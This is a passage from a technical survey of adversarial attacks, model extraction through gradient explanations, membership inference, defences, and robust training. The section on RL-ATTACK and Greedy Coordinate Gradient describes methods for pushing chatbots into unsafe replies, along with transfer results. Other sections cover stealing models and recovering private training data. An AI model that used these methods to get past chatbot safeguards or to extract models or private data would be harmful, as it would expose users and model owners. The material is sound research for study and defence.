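Many services return less than a full list of probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service that reported scores for only some categories, and still made it output categories they chose. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), a later version of the same work, also covers services that return only the top label. Attacking these services is much harder because most small changes to a picture don't change the label, so they give the attacker no information. One solution is to send many noisy copies of the picture and count how often each label appears, which gives a graded signal but takes many more queries.

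### Attacks on text with and without probabilities

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. It then replaces up to three of the most influential words or punctuation marks with candidates from a small network trained by reinforcement learning to find damaging replacements. The table compares it with other attacks on two standard datasets.

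| Attack | Output it uses | SNLI: accuracy left | SNLI: queries | MNLI: accuracy left | MNLI: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | Probabilities | 2.0% | 13 | 0.9% | 15 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Probabilities | 5.7% | 16 | 7.9% | 19 |
| TextFooler | Probabilities | 4.0% | 60 | 9.6% | 78 |
| Four label-only attacks | Labels | 1.3% | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1,000 |

Without access to the probabilities, the attacks needed many more queries but still succeeded. Chen and colleagues caution against comparing the results directly, because the label-only attacks had a far larger query budget. The query counts for RL-ATTACK also exclude those used to train it.

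Token probabilities are similarly useful for attacking chatbots. Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses most of its computation to find the true loss for each candidate prompt, and that loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the reply the attacker wants. An attacker who can get those probabilities can therefore still test candidates, and loses only the use of the gradient to choose which ones to test.

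Fine-tuning services let customers train a private model further on their own examples, and often report the training loss so that customers can follow progress. Labunets and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can use this loss to judge how close a candidate prompt is to producing a chosen reply. A company that hides its model's weights and token probabilities may therefore still reveal similar information through its fine-tuning service.

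### Using another model's gradient

An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one model and also fools another. Biggio and colleagues relied on transfer for their attacker with limited knowledge, who trained a substitute model on labels from the target. Papernot and colleagues later attacked real online services this way, using the substitute's Jacobian to choose which inputs to have the target label next.

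Transfer works because models trained for the same task tend to have related gradients. If a substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, it is more than five times as closely aligned with the target's gradient as the 50-direction estimate above. Computing it takes one backward pass on the substitute and no queries to the target. Carlini and Wagner recommend a larger $\kappa$ for transfer attacks, to leave a margin for differences between the models.

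The substitute must itself have a usable gradient. In the experiments of Ross and Doshi-Velez, most pictures made using distilled networks failed to fool any network, while pictures made using ordinary networks fooled the distilled ones. *ZOO* reports that the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues had succeeded only on small networks for handwritten digits, and describes it as hard to scale to ImageNet. Training a substitute for a large classifier takes a lot of data, and any difference between the substitute and the target weakens the attack.

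*RL-ATTACK* includes a recent test of transfer to chatbots. To save money, Chen and colleagues trained their attacker against Llama Guard 4, an open-weight model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, then used it on chatbots it had never queried. They also tried an untrained attacker to see how much the training had helped. They used two automatic judges to decide whether each reply was unsafe.

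| Target | Judge | Unsafe replies, trained attacker | Unsafe replies, untrained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 4 | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | OpenAI's moderation tool | 19.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama Guard 4 | 88.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | OpenAI's moderation tool | 58.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama Guard 4 | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI's moderation tool | 16.0% | 15.6% |

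Training on the stand-in usually added about 5 percentage points or less. The standard errors for the trained attacker were between 2.6 and 4.9 points, so only the 19.5-point gain on GPT-3.5-Turbo is clearly more than noise. Llama Guard is a classifier, not a copy of any of these chatbots, so a closer stand-in might have transferred better.

Chen and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models because their providers ban accounts that send even a few harmful prompts. Such bans can limit query attacks, but they don't work against someone who has downloaded the weights. A transfer attack is harder to stop, since the attacker develops it on other models and may need only one query to the target.

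### Explaining a model without gradients

The deletion step in *RL-ATTACK* is also one of the oldest ways to explain a model, known as occlusion. It removes or covers one part of the input at a time and measures how much the output falls. A 224 by 224 picture divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 196 patches, so occlusion takes 197 queries, one for each patch and one for the original picture. The result is as coarse as the Grad-CAM maps described earlier, but occlusion measures the effect of covering each patch, so it doesn't miss a feature just because the slope at the original picture is flat.

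Occlusion can still miss features that duplicate each other. If the output is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, so both score zero even though the output depends on them. SHAP, which averages over combinations of features, gives each input a score of one half. But $N$ features have $2^N$ combinations. A prompt of 15 sentences has 32,768, and a picture with 196 patches has far too many to try, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of the combinations.

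LIME, another popular method, removes random combinations of features and fits a linear model to the results. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, give it up to 1,000 queries per prompt. For their own method, they collect prompts and replies from the target model and train a surrogate to tell which ones belong together. They then use the surrogate to train a small network that picks out the prompt sentences responsible for a given sentence of the reply. Training takes 20,000 queries, as many as LIME uses on 20 prompts at its limit, and explaining a new prompt takes none.

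To test it, Rezaee and colleagues had language models write short biographies from lists of facts. They then asked for one new biography using only the sentences an explanation had selected, and another using only the rest. A separate model judged how well each new biography supported the original sentence. The score is the first judgement minus the second, so higher is better. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

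| Explanation method | Access to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model which sentences mattered | Outputs | 0.289 |
| LIME | Outputs | 0.250 |
| Trained surrogate | Outputs | 0.228 |
| Matching words in the prompt and the reply | None | 0.180 |
| Expected Gradients with one baseline | Gradients | 0.160 |
| Random sentences | None | −0.283 |

The gradient method did worse than the methods that used only outputs. This may be due more to the scoring than to gradients, because Rezaee and colleagues added up the token scores in each sentence and kept every sentence with a positive total. The task is also easy, since simple word matching scores close to the surrogate without using the model. Asking the model about itself was unreliable. It gave the best score in the table for Gemma but only 0.066 for Llama 3.1 8B, where the surrogate scored 0.108.

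Simple occlusion also did well. It scored 0.123 on Llama, slightly more than the surrogate, but it used the probabilities of the tokens in the original reply. Occlusion needs only 16 queries for a prompt of 15 sentences, so the surrogate would have to explain about 1,250 such prompts before it saved any queries.

A surrogate learns which sentences tend to go together, so unlike occlusion, it may link a reply to a sentence on the same topic that didn't influence it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their results as possible evidence of causes, not proof.

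### How much each side loses

An attacker can use a much rougher approximate gradient than an investigator can. A direction whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.018 can guide an attack, but it would look like noise as a saliency map. An investigator who wants the sensitivity of every pixel needs close to the full 150,529 queries for each picture. A few hundred patches are enough for most questions about a picture, though, so not having gradients matters much less than that number suggests.

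An attacker can also check the result more easily than an investigator can. One query to the target shows whether a prompt or picture made on a substitute fools it. An explanation taken from a surrogate may be right about the surrogate but wrong about the target. To find out, the investigator has to change the target's input and observe its output, which is the same work that occlusion requires.

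Gradient masking can also mislead investigators. If a defence rounds every pixel, a saliency map of the whole system is blank, and a distilled network's probability gradients may be zero for almost every picture. An investigator who has the weights can use the same workarounds as an attacker, such as differentiating logits instead of probabilities, but someone who receives only the finished map may take it as evidence that the model ignores most of its input.

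Explaining a model and attacking it differ most in how much they require access to its internals. Attribution patching, circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens all need the model's activations, and ordinary queries can't reveal which attention head or neuron produced an answer. An attacker can usually do without that knowledge, but an investigator who wants to know how the model reached an answer, and not only which words or pixels affected it, has no comparable substitute for the activations.

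## What published gradient explanations give away

A company can keep a model's weights private and still return an explanation with each answer. If the explanation is an input gradient, users receive something they would normally need the weights to compute. With enough of these gradients, a user can build a copy of the model, which is called model extraction. Explanations can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

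### A linear model leaks in one query

The gradient of a linear score $w\cdot x + b$ is $w$, so a single explanation contains every weight. Subtracting $w\cdot x$ from the score then gives $b$. If the service uses logistic regression, it returns a probability $f$ instead of a score, and the gradient of that probability is $f(1-f)\,w$. The user knows $f$ and can divide by $f(1-f)$ to get $w$.

The four-input classifier from the earlier attack example has weights $(3, -2, 0.5, -0.1)$ and gave a score of 0.55. The matching probability is 0.634, so $f(1-f)$ is 0.232 and the service would return the gradient $(0.696, -0.464, 0.116, -0.023)$. Dividing by 0.232 recovers the weights, apart from rounding. According to *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), recovering a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits with 784 weights takes one query with a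 gradient and 784 without.

### Reconstructing a two-layer network

Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ ReLUs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i\cdot x,\, 0).$$

The gradient of this network is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the hidden units that are on. It stays constant as the input moves, then jumps when a unit switches on or off, and the jump contains that unit's weights. The attacker can submit any input and receives the exact output and gradient. The reconstruction goes as follows:

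1. Choose a random straight line through the space of inputs and query two distant points on it.
2. Query the midpoint. Keep the left half if the gradient changes there, and the right half otherwise. Repeat until the two ends are so close that probably only one unit switches between them.
3. Subtract one end's gradient from the other's. The difference is $w_iA_i$ if the unit switched on and $-w_iA_i$ if it switched off.
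4. Continue along the line until all $h$ units have turned up.
5. Query $2h$ more points and solve a set of linear equations to settle the signs.

For example, let $f(x) = 2\max(x_1,0) - 3\max(x_2,0)$. When $x_1$ is positive, the gradient is $(2, 0)$ for negative $x_2$ and $(2, -3)$ for positive $x_2$. The difference, $(0, -3)$, gives the second unit's weights. But a unit computing $-3\max(-x_2, 0)$ would cause the same jump in the gradient by switching off as $x_2$ becomes positive, so the attacker needs the last step to tell the two units apart.

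The whole procedure takes on the order of $h\log h$ queries, however many inputs the network has. Learning from predictions alone takes at least on the order of $dh$ queries, because the network has $dh + h$ weights and each prediction supplies one number. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. Getting that many numbers takes about 78,500 predictions but only about 100 gradients. Milli and colleagues also give a version of their algorithm that estimates each gradient from about $d$ predictions. Anything the gradients reveal in this case can therefore be learned from predictions too, but using gradients reduces the number of queries by a factor of roughly $d$.

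The proof requires the vectors $A_i$ to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. It also needs exact gradients. If the service added fresh noise to each one, every pair of gradients would differ and the search in step 2 would not work as written.

### Deeper networks

For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions. A small convolutional copy reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

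In *MEGEX*, Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) extracted a copy of a 34-layer residual network without using any real pictures. The attacker trains a generator network to produce pictures on which the copy and the target disagree. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the disagreement, which depends on the target's input gradient. Earlier attacks estimated this gradient with extra queries, but MEGEX takes it from the explanation.

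After 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the MEGEX copy reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the target and 80.6% for a copy made by an earlier attack that didn't use explanations. The paper that introduced the earlier attack reported 88.1%, so the gain from explanations may be closer to 4 points than 12. Explanations made no difference on photographs of house numbers. MEGEX also assumes that each explanation includes the gradients for all ten categories, which is more than a service would return if it explained only its chosen answer.

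In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 attack studies and single out one experiment for comparing attacks with and without explanations more cleanly. Adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. These gains are useful but far from the thousandfold saving for a linear model.

Recovering the exact weights of a deep network is harder than imitating its answers, and so far it works only on small networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) extracts trained ReLU networks with four and six hidden layers, each 16 units wide. The copies agree with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. This attack uses only the predicted labels, so withholding explanations would not have stopped it. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model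 Extraction* (2026) describes how attackers can measure the slope on either side of the point where a ReLU switches when a service returns numerical outputs. This gives them the same jump in slope that Milli and colleagues read from two gradients.

### Smoothed and coarser explanations

In experiments by Milli and colleagues, SmoothGrad gave practically no protection, even though they tuned it to produce the best-looking maps. Averaging removes much of the speckle but evidently leaves enough information to train a copy. The evidence on MEGEX is more mixed. Oksuz and colleagues report that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped the attacker on pictures of clothing and house numbers, but less so on CIFAR-10.

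Removing the signs protects a linear model better. If the service returns only absolute values, as in the original saliency maps, the attacker learns the size of each weight but not its sign. The attacker can find the signs with one extra prediction per input, but this simple approach takes about as many queries as learning from predictions alone.

Explanations that only rank the features may give away very little. *Cutpurse* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack that copies models of tabular data, using LIME or SHAP to decide which features to vary next. Across six datasets and five types of model, choosing features by their ranking had no consistent advantage over choosing them at random. LIME's output also includes the boundaries of the ranges it divides each feature into, and these improved the copy's agreement with the target by up to 41 points. But by default the boundaries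 are quartiles of background data, and attackers can estimate these from their own data. An improved attack that used no explanations beat the original by 7 points on models with continuous features, even when the original had LIME's boundaries. These results do not carry over to gradients, which specify a direction as well as the importance of each feature.

### From a copy to an attack

An attacker who has a copy of a model can use the copy's gradients for a transfer attack on the original. Training the copy to match the original's gradients should make transfer more likely. Miura et al. and Magara et al. both mention such attacks as a danger, but neither group measured how often they succeed.

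If a service returns raw gradients, the attacker doesn't need a copy of the model and can run projected gradient descent on the service itself, with one query per step. A few dozen steps are often enough, so this could take fewer queries than extraction. With a copy, though, the attacker can prepare many adversarial examples without sending the attempts to the service.

### Whose records were in the training data

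A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was used to train a model. If the model comes from a clinic, the answer may reveal that someone was a patient there. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, reduce each explanation $\phi$ to one number, the spread of its entries:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2.$$

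The attack classifies a record as a training record if this number is below a threshold. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples, so the model is usually more confident about them. The gradient of a probability is small when the model is confident, as the formula of Biggio and colleagues showed, so its entries have a small spread. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains "shadow models" on similar data and uses the fact that they know which records those models were trained on.

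Half the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 100% | 75% | Worked |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98% | 52% | Worked |
| CIFAR-100 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Hospital (diabetes patients) | 64% | 61% | Ineffective |
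| Adult (census records) | 85% | 85% | Ineffective |

The last two models had hardly overfitted, so they behaved much the same on training records as on others. The image models had overfitted badly, but the spread of the gradient varied so much from image to image that it hid the difference between training images and others. Attacks using SmoothGrad or LIME also did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that explanations help an attacker who already knows the model's loss on the record, which can't be computed without the correct label.

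Later attacks succeeded in some of the cases where these had failed. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports that an explanation-based attack of this type was right 59% to 62% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 71% to 78% on CIFAR-100. But average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an attacker can be sure about any one person. When the threshold was set so that only one in 1,000 pictures from outside the training set was wrongly flagged, the attack found at most 0.6% of the training pictures.

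Ben Hmida and colleagues then built a stronger attack. They trained its shadow model on some of the target's own training pictures and took the examples of non-members from a different distribution. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 training pictures found at the same false-alarm rate.

| Explanation | Usual shadow model | Stronger attack | Stronger attack, no shared training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
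| SmoothGrad | 0.07% | 10.38% | 5.72% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52% | 4.88% | 5.20% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11% | 0.95% | 0.93% |
| LIME | 0.37% | 10.26% | 4.60% |

These figures are close to a worst case, because Ben Hmida and colleagues kept the best of 20 runs. Part of the improvement may also come from learning to tell two kinds of picture apart. Even so, LIME no longer looks safe. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) uses LIME and counterfactual explanations (similar inputs that get a different answer) to estimate how far a record is from the decision boundary. It reports success rates of up to 95% with one query per record, after calibration on about 30 records.

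An explanation can also expose the input it explains. For a linear model, gradient times input gives feature $i$ the score $R_i = w_ix_i$. Anyone who knows the weights and sees a customer's explanation can divide each score by its weight to recover that customer's data, except for features whose weight is zero. This works even if the customer's data was not used in training.

### What the remedies cost

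Ben Hmida and colleagues clipped extreme values in the explanations, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. For plain saliency maps on CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of training pictures an attacker could identify from 5.24% to 0.06%. They report an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%, but they measured usefulness by how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. A blank map would get a perfect score, so we don't know how much less faithful the maps became. Noise may also do little to stop an attacker from copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test in which perturbing the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. If the noise is fresh for each query, an attacker can also reduce it tenfold by averaging 100 repeated queries.

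**Differential privacy** mathematically limits how much any single training record can affect the result. The usual method clips each example's parameter gradient during training and adds noise. Explanations computed from the finished model without using the training data again have the same guarantee. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' comparison, differential privacy reduced the share found through Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-100 from 16.42% to 0.68%, but the classifiers lost 2.5% to 10% of their performance. The formal guarantee was weak, because their CIFAR-10 privacy setting of 8 allowed one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^8$, or almost 3,000, plus a small allowance.

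A gradient can still describe a privately trained model exactly, but that model differs from one trained without privacy and is often worse. Oksuz and colleagues report that practical settings can substantially damage explanations as well as accuracy. Differentially private training also neither stops anyone from copying the model nor protects the customer's input.

**Top features only.** Suppose a service with a 784-input linear model returns only the ten largest values of gradient times input. An attacker can set all but ten inputs to zero, learn those ten weights, and repeat with the next ten, recovering all the weights in 79 queries. Results from Magara and colleagues suggest that publishing a ranking without numbers is safer. Both methods hide the weaker features from the user, and one of those may be the shortcut an investigator is looking for. Ben Hmida and colleagues set weak values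 to zero on a road-sign classifier, with no other change. The share of training pictures found fell from 5.48% to zero, but the maps became more than twice as sensitive to small changes in the input.

**Query limits** leave each explanation fully faithful. They would stop an attack that needs 20 million queries, but not an attack that needs only one or ten. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts to avoid them. The limits also restrict honest investigators, since methods such as occlusion take many queries per picture.

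*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes a defence that tries to choose explanations that are faithful but of little use to someone trying to steal the model. The service explains only one kind of decision, such as a refused loan. Oksuz and colleagues describe these as faithful logical explanations that leak less about the decision boundary, but the defence does not make gradients safe to publish.

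### Attacks on deployed services

Several large cloud platforms have offered explanations to customers. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Watson, Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex as using LIME or SHAP. Miura and colleagues note that Google Cloud also offered gradient-based explanations.

Oksuz and colleagues describe a study that used Google, Microsoft and IBM services to reconstruct customers' private inputs from SHAP-style explanations. The attacker first used their own queries to learn how inputs and explanations were related, then applied that relationship to another person's explanation.

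There appears to be no public record of a criminal or a competitor stealing a deployed model through its gradient explanations. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because the review by Oksuz and colleagues covers research rather than security incidents, and a service's operator might not notice an attack that takes ten ordinary-looking queries.

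## Training models to be robust and to have clearer gradients

Developers can also change the model itself through training, rather than only limiting queries or giving coarser explanations. Ideally, training would make a model's gradients easier for investigators to read and less useful to attackers. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that this is partly possible, with some loss of accuracy. Researchers disagree about why it works.

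### Penalising the gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez started from an objection to smoothing methods such as SmoothGrad. Attackers use the raw gradient, including the speckle. An explanation that averages the speckle away may hide the fact that the model really is sensitive to background pixels. They proposed changing the model instead, so that its raw gradient would need no smoothing. Their training objective is

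$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x,y)\rVert_2^2,$$

where the first term is the usual loss, the second is the squared length of the input gradient, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To train on this sum, the computer has to differentiate an input gradient with respect to the weights. Drucker and LeCun introduced the technique in the early 1990s as "double backpropagation", in the hope that less sensitive networks would do better on new data. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments it slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

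They made fast gradient sign pictures against each of several models and tested every model on all of them, using three sets of small pictures of digits and letters. On pictures made against other models, the penalised models generally kept the highest accuracy when the changes were large. Adversarially trained models sometimes did slightly better for changes up to 0.3, the size used in their training. But pictures made with the penalised models' own gradients still fooled them and all the other models, so the penalty did not stop an attacker who had the weights.

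Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested two attacks that try to make a model predict a chosen digit. They used the saliency map attack on MNIST and the fast gradient sign method, repeated in small steps, on photographs of house numbers. The pictures made against penalised models often looked more like the target than the original digit, so accuracy was no longer a useful measure. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore asked 11 people which labels seemed most plausible for 30 of the altered pictures. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the pictures made against the penalised model and 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one. They found the model's mistake reasonable in 41.8% of cases for the penalised model and 26.0% for the ordinary one. On the house numbers, these figures were 81.5% and 63.3%. The p-values for the differences in reasonable mistakes were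 0.07 and 0.08, so chance remains a possible explanation. The study also did not include adversarially trained models.

### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training looks like a different approach, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that for small budgets it amounts to almost the same thing. Suppose training minimises the average of the loss before and after an attack. By the dual-norm result, the worst change within a budget $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_*$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. The average is therefore

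$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\lVert g\rVert_*.$$

With a Euclidean budget, the penalty is on the length of the gradient. This is the older method of double backpropagation, except that the length is not squared. With a max-norm budget, the penalty is on the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives.

The four-input classifier from the earlier attack example had a score of 0.55, which gives a loss of 0.455 for the category "accept". The attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ raised the loss to 0.698, so the average of the two losses is 0.577. The absolute derivatives of the loss add up to 2.05, so the penalty formula gives $0.455 + 0.05 \times 2.05 = 0.558$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the average and the formula differ by at most 0.0002.

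The equivalence weakens as the budget grows, because the penalty depends only on the slope at the training picture and the loss can curve upwards beyond it. This may be one reason why the penalised models remained vulnerable to white-box attacks. Training with projected gradient descent instead searches for points with high loss anywhere within the budget.

### Readable gradients in robust models

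Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarially trained classifiers have gradients people can interpret. Parts of the object are visible in the saliency map, whereas an ordinary network's map looks mostly like noise. The difference is clearer when a picture is changed repeatedly to raise a category's score. With an ordinary network, the result is usually a grainy version of the original, whereas with an adversarially trained one it resembles the category.

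The effect also appears without adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found it with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions for many noisy copies of a picture. SmoothGrad similarly averages gradients over noisy copies, so a SmoothGrad map describes a smoothed version of the network more exactly than it describes the network itself. This supports Ross and Doshi-Velez's objection.

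People judged most of these gradients by eye. Shah and colleagues provided better evidence by using BlockMNIST and DiffROAR to test whether the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlight informative pixels.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, give a mathematical reason to expect the link. Take a linear classifier that chooses between two categories by the sign of $z\cdot x$. The smallest Euclidean change that flips its answer has length

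$$\rho(x) = \frac{|z\cdot x|}{\lVert z\rVert}.$$

The gradient of the score is $z$, so the same formula measures how closely the gradient and the input point in the same direction. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment. For the input $(3, 4)$, a linear classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ has a robustness of 3. One with weights $(3, 4)$, whose gradient equals the input, has a robustness of 5, the highest possible.

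In a ReLU network, the equality fails for two reasons. First, each logit includes a contribution from the network's bias terms as well as $x\cdot\nabla_x S$. Second, the distance to the boundary depends on the difference between two logits, while the saliency map is computed from only one.

Etmann and colleagues used double backpropagation to train models of varying robustness on MNIST and ImageNet. As median robustness increased, median alignment rose steadily on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Across individual pictures, however, alignment and robustness were closely correlated in the MNIST example they show but not visibly correlated in any of the ImageNet models. A clear map for one photograph is therefore no evidence that the model's answer for that photograph is hard to change.

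Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity. A map scores highly if it resembles the picture, and guided backpropagation produces such maps even when the network's weights are random.

### Training for readable gradients

If robustness makes gradients readable, training for readable gradients might make a model robust. Noack and colleagues tested this by adding two terms to the loss. One encourages the gradient of the correct category's logit to point in the same direction as a target map, and the other keeps that gradient short. They made the target maps by applying SmoothGrad to other networks. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 against an attack using 40 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255.

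| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on the size of all logit gradients | 85.4% | 2.5% |
| Matching randomly shuffled maps | 85.7% | 1.9% |
| Matching maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 1.8% |
| Matching maps from an adversarially trained network | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 25.4% |

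The shuffled maps contain the same numbers as the maps from the adversarially trained network, so the arrangement of those numbers must account for the difference between 1.9% and 14.3%. A second experiment on MNIST supports this conclusion. As the share of shuffled pixels rose from 10% to 100%, the gradients became shorter, but the networks became less robust.

Noack and colleagues' method needs a robust network to supply the maps, so they do not offer it as a practical defence. This also makes the result harder to interpret, because a network trained to copy a robust network's gradients may become robust for reasons unrelated to how readable those gradients are.

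Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided this problem by using targets that did not come from a robust classifier. They trained the gradient of every category's output to match a target direction for that category. In one version, the target for "cat" points from the current picture towards the average of all the cats in the training set. The best version uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Such a model estimates which changes make a picture more typical of all pictures, and which make it more typical of one category. By Bayes' rule, the classifier's ideal gradient is the difference:

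$$\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid c) - \nabla_x\log p(x).$$

Ganz and colleagues tested an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Of the methods in the table, only adversarial training used altered pictures during training.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Euclidean budget 0.5 | Max-norm budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards the category average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
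| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, max norm | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

A vision transformer trained from scratch with the diffusion targets reached 61.0% accuracy under the Euclidean attack, compared with 43.0% for Euclidean adversarial training. The targets also did better on a dataset with only 5,000 training pictures. Adding them to an established form of adversarial training raised max-norm accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8%.

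These results show that training for suitable gradients can produce substantial robustness, but it isn't clear that readability is the cause. A blurry average of all cat pictures is a crude guide to what a person looks for in a cat, yet using such averages as targets raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack from zero to 47.3%. The robustness may instead arise because targets that change smoothly from one picture to the next make the network's gradients smoother.

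Readable gradients can't guarantee robustness either. Srinivas and Fleuret's trick of adding one function to every logit could make the map of a single logit look sensible without making the model harder to attack. Noack and colleagues' method constrains only one logit per picture, so in principle a network could satisfy the constraint this way. A single added function can't match ten different targets, so the trick can't explain the result of Ganz and colleagues as easily.

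### Gradients and the data manifold

One explanation starts from how small a part of the space of possible pictures real photographs make up. Researchers often imagine these photographs on a thin curved surface called the data manifold. Moving along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, and moving off it produces something like static.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split the gradient at a picture into a part along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. If one adds a very small amount of random noise $u$, the output changes by about $g\cdot u$. The share of the average squared change that comes from off-manifold noise is then

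$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

If a gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 1 off it, the off-surface part makes up $1/10$ of its squared length. So a model that is much less sensitive to static than to realistic changes must have a gradient that looks like a realistic change.

Adversarial training and gradient penalties discourage sensitivity in every direction, yet they favour gradients along the surface. Srinivas and colleagues explain that the model must stay sensitive to differences between real pictures, which all lie on the surface, to keep the ordinary loss low. Sensitivity to static doesn't lower that loss, so the penalty can remove it.

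They also prove that an ideal classifier's gradients would highlight only the parts of a picture that carry information about its category. If the background is unrelated to whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, the gradients would not highlight it. In their experiments, models with greater off-manifold robustness had gradients more like those of an image generator. They identify a regime of "excessive robustness" as well. A model that did not respond to any small change, even a meaningful one, could not distinguish similar categories.

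### Non-robust features and superposition

The manifold account explains the readability of robust gradients better than the vulnerability of ordinary networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues traced the vulnerability to the data. Pictures contain patterns that help predict the category but that people don't notice and a small perturbation can reverse. An ordinary network uses these "non-robust features" because they improve its accuracy. In one experiment, networks trained only on adversarial pictures, labelled with the attacker's wrong categories, still classified normal pictures correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the category in normal pictures. Adversarial training makes such patterns unreliable, so the network has to use features that people can see.

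This account explains little of what happens inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples are caused by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If a feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising the activation of each of those others by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the feature's own activation. Random inputs rarely push all of them the same way, but an attacker can. The resulting perturbation looks like noise because the features it activates are unrelated.

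In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a small network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis used a similar network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. More superposition made it more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In an 18-layer ImageNet network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a network's activations using a few features at a time, reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately.

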